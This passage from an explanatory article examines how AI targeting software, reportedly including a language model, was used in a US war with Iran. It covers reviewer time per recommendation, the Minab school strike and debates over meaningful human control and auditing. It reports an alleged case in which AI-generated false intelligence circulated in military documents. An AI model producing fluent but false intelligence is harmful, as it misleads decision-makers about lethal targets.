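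Several accounts also report that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry cite the *Washington Post* for this, and Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* quotes a similar NBC News report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed only the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift through data in seconds. It is therefore fairly well established that the software included a language model, but not what the model wrote for users or whether it gave reasons for choosing a target.

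The model may have changed since then. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports that the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use. In May, the Pentagon increased from one to eight the number of companies authorised to supply AI models for its most secret networks. Any test of how users respond to one model's explanations would need to be repeated for the next model.

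#### What users see

Palantir's public demonstrations show some of the interface. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that must not be struck. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes an aircraft or other platform, and a munition, to use against each target.

A yellow box, like a saliency map, shows an analyst where to look but not why the software identified the object as a target. Public descriptions don't establish whether she can see the software's confidence level, when someone last verified the intelligence, or which of the 150 sources a recommendation came from. The classified version may well show more than the demonstrations do.

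Secrecy also limits what an interface can explain, because the strongest reason for a recommendation may come from a source the user isn't cleared to see. AI could help. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, told lawmakers that forces had used AI tools in the Iran war to lower the classification of secret intelligence quickly, so that drone operators could receive it sooner. An operator who receives the evidence itself can judge it, which she can't do if she is told only that secret evidence exists.

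### How long a reviewer might have

Officials have not published how many people reviewed each target in Iran or how long they took, but other reported figures give a sense of scale. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Separately, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war. If each recommendation gets the same attention:

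time per recommendation = number of reviewers × time each one works ÷ (number of recommendations × reviewers needed for each)

| Recommendations | Assumed reviewers | Time for each recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in an hour | 20, one for each recommendation | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 in an hour | 20, two for each recommendation | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 in an hour | 200, one for each recommendation | 12 minutes |
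| 1,000 in a day | 20, each working 12 hours, one for each recommendation | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 in a day | 20, each working 12 hours, one for each recommendation | 2.9 minutes |

The last row uses a figure that Kane and Chaudhry take from a book about the programme. None of the rows describes what happened in Iran. The actual rate of work may differ from the hourly capacity, staff may discard many recommendations at once, and planners prepare some targets long before a war. Lawyers and commanders also review targets after the analysts do.

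The table does show how much depends on the number of reviewers. In the Australian experiment, people took less than 20 seconds on average to choose correctly between two vehicles. Seventy-two seconds might therefore be enough to compare a few numbers or notice a clear warning, but rarely enough to open an intelligence report, compare old and new satellite pictures and ask another analyst about the difference.

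### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the targeting is a Bloomberg investigation, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

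The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. The site was entered into Maven with the old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

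The officials said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some of Central Command's staff relied too much on its AI. Some of these staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. In the terms of DARPA's programme, they had a wrong mental model of when the system would fail. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

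*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. An official quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described the investigation as ongoing. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, but this would be a failure whether or not AI was involved. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. It is still unclear how much the AI contributed.

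If the reported sequence is right, an explanation of the AI's reasoning could have made the error more convincing. An explanation such as "recommended because the site belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's naval division" would have described the computation faithfully and repeated the mistake in the data. A reviewer would have needed the date of the last verification, a recent picture or the note from 2019. By the value-of-information test, these could have changed her decision because she didn't already have them.

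According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence against an answer as well as for it. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning about stale data, but they will need to know which records the functions can search, because an analyst's note in an unconnected system would still produce no warning.

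A second reported failure involves the kind of fluent but unreliable text that language models can produce. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter asking inspectors general to examine both Minab and a military interdiction that was called off. In the interdiction case, a Special Operations headquarters had allegedly distributed intelligence containing false AI-generated information. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. If the account of the interdiction is accurate, the intelligence's recipients may have seen a finished document with no sign of which sentences AI had written.

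### What an approval shows

Military officials argue that AI supports human judgement and that people still make the decisions. Cooper said the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Melissa Johnson, an acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, said AI was meant to enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the same command, was more cautious, saying that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force and that operators must remain confident that force is applied only where they intend.

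Working faster can help forces act lawfully if staff use the time they save for checking, and slower methods don't guarantee fewer mistakes. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who used no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair test would compare similar strikes planned with and without AI.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) disputes the claim that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and finds no evidence for it. However, a rise in deaths doesn't prove the opposite, because the number and location of strikes may also have changed.

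Critics of the officials' position doubt that human approval means much. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses argued that pressing an approval button does not show that a person controls the decision, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target and that mistakes would follow.

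Some of the Army's own researchers accept the principle behind this criticism. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, cite a widely used definition of meaningful human control, which rules out pressing a button in response to a computer's indications without cognitive clarity or awareness. They add that planning software can raise the same problem as autonomous weapons if it reduces people to supervising outputs they don't understand.

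Madison and colleagues also describe how commanders check that subordinates have understood them. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out their tasks and manage the risks. The commander can question them and correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts. A language model can produce text that looks like a back briefing, but the reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with its recommendation. The procedure might work better in reverse, with the officer having to state why the target is valid and when someone last confirmed it before she can approve it. This would be a form of cognitive forcing, but at 72 seconds a target she would soon give stock answers.

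The officials and their critics partly answer different questions. David Petraeus, a former general and CIA director, said in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* that he believed a human had made the decision at Minab with help from AI. Even if he is right, that person may have had no means of discovering the mistake. In March, more than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether "a human [did] verify the accuracy of this target". A record that someone approved the strike would not answer either question.

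Better records might make it easier to check decisions afterwards. Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston spoke at the hearing about such audits. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. To check a single strike, investigators would need to know what was on the screen, which version of the model produced it, which sources the reviewer opened and how long she spent on them. These records could show, for example, that an officer approved a target 20 seconds after opening it without looking at any source, which a record of the approval alone would not.
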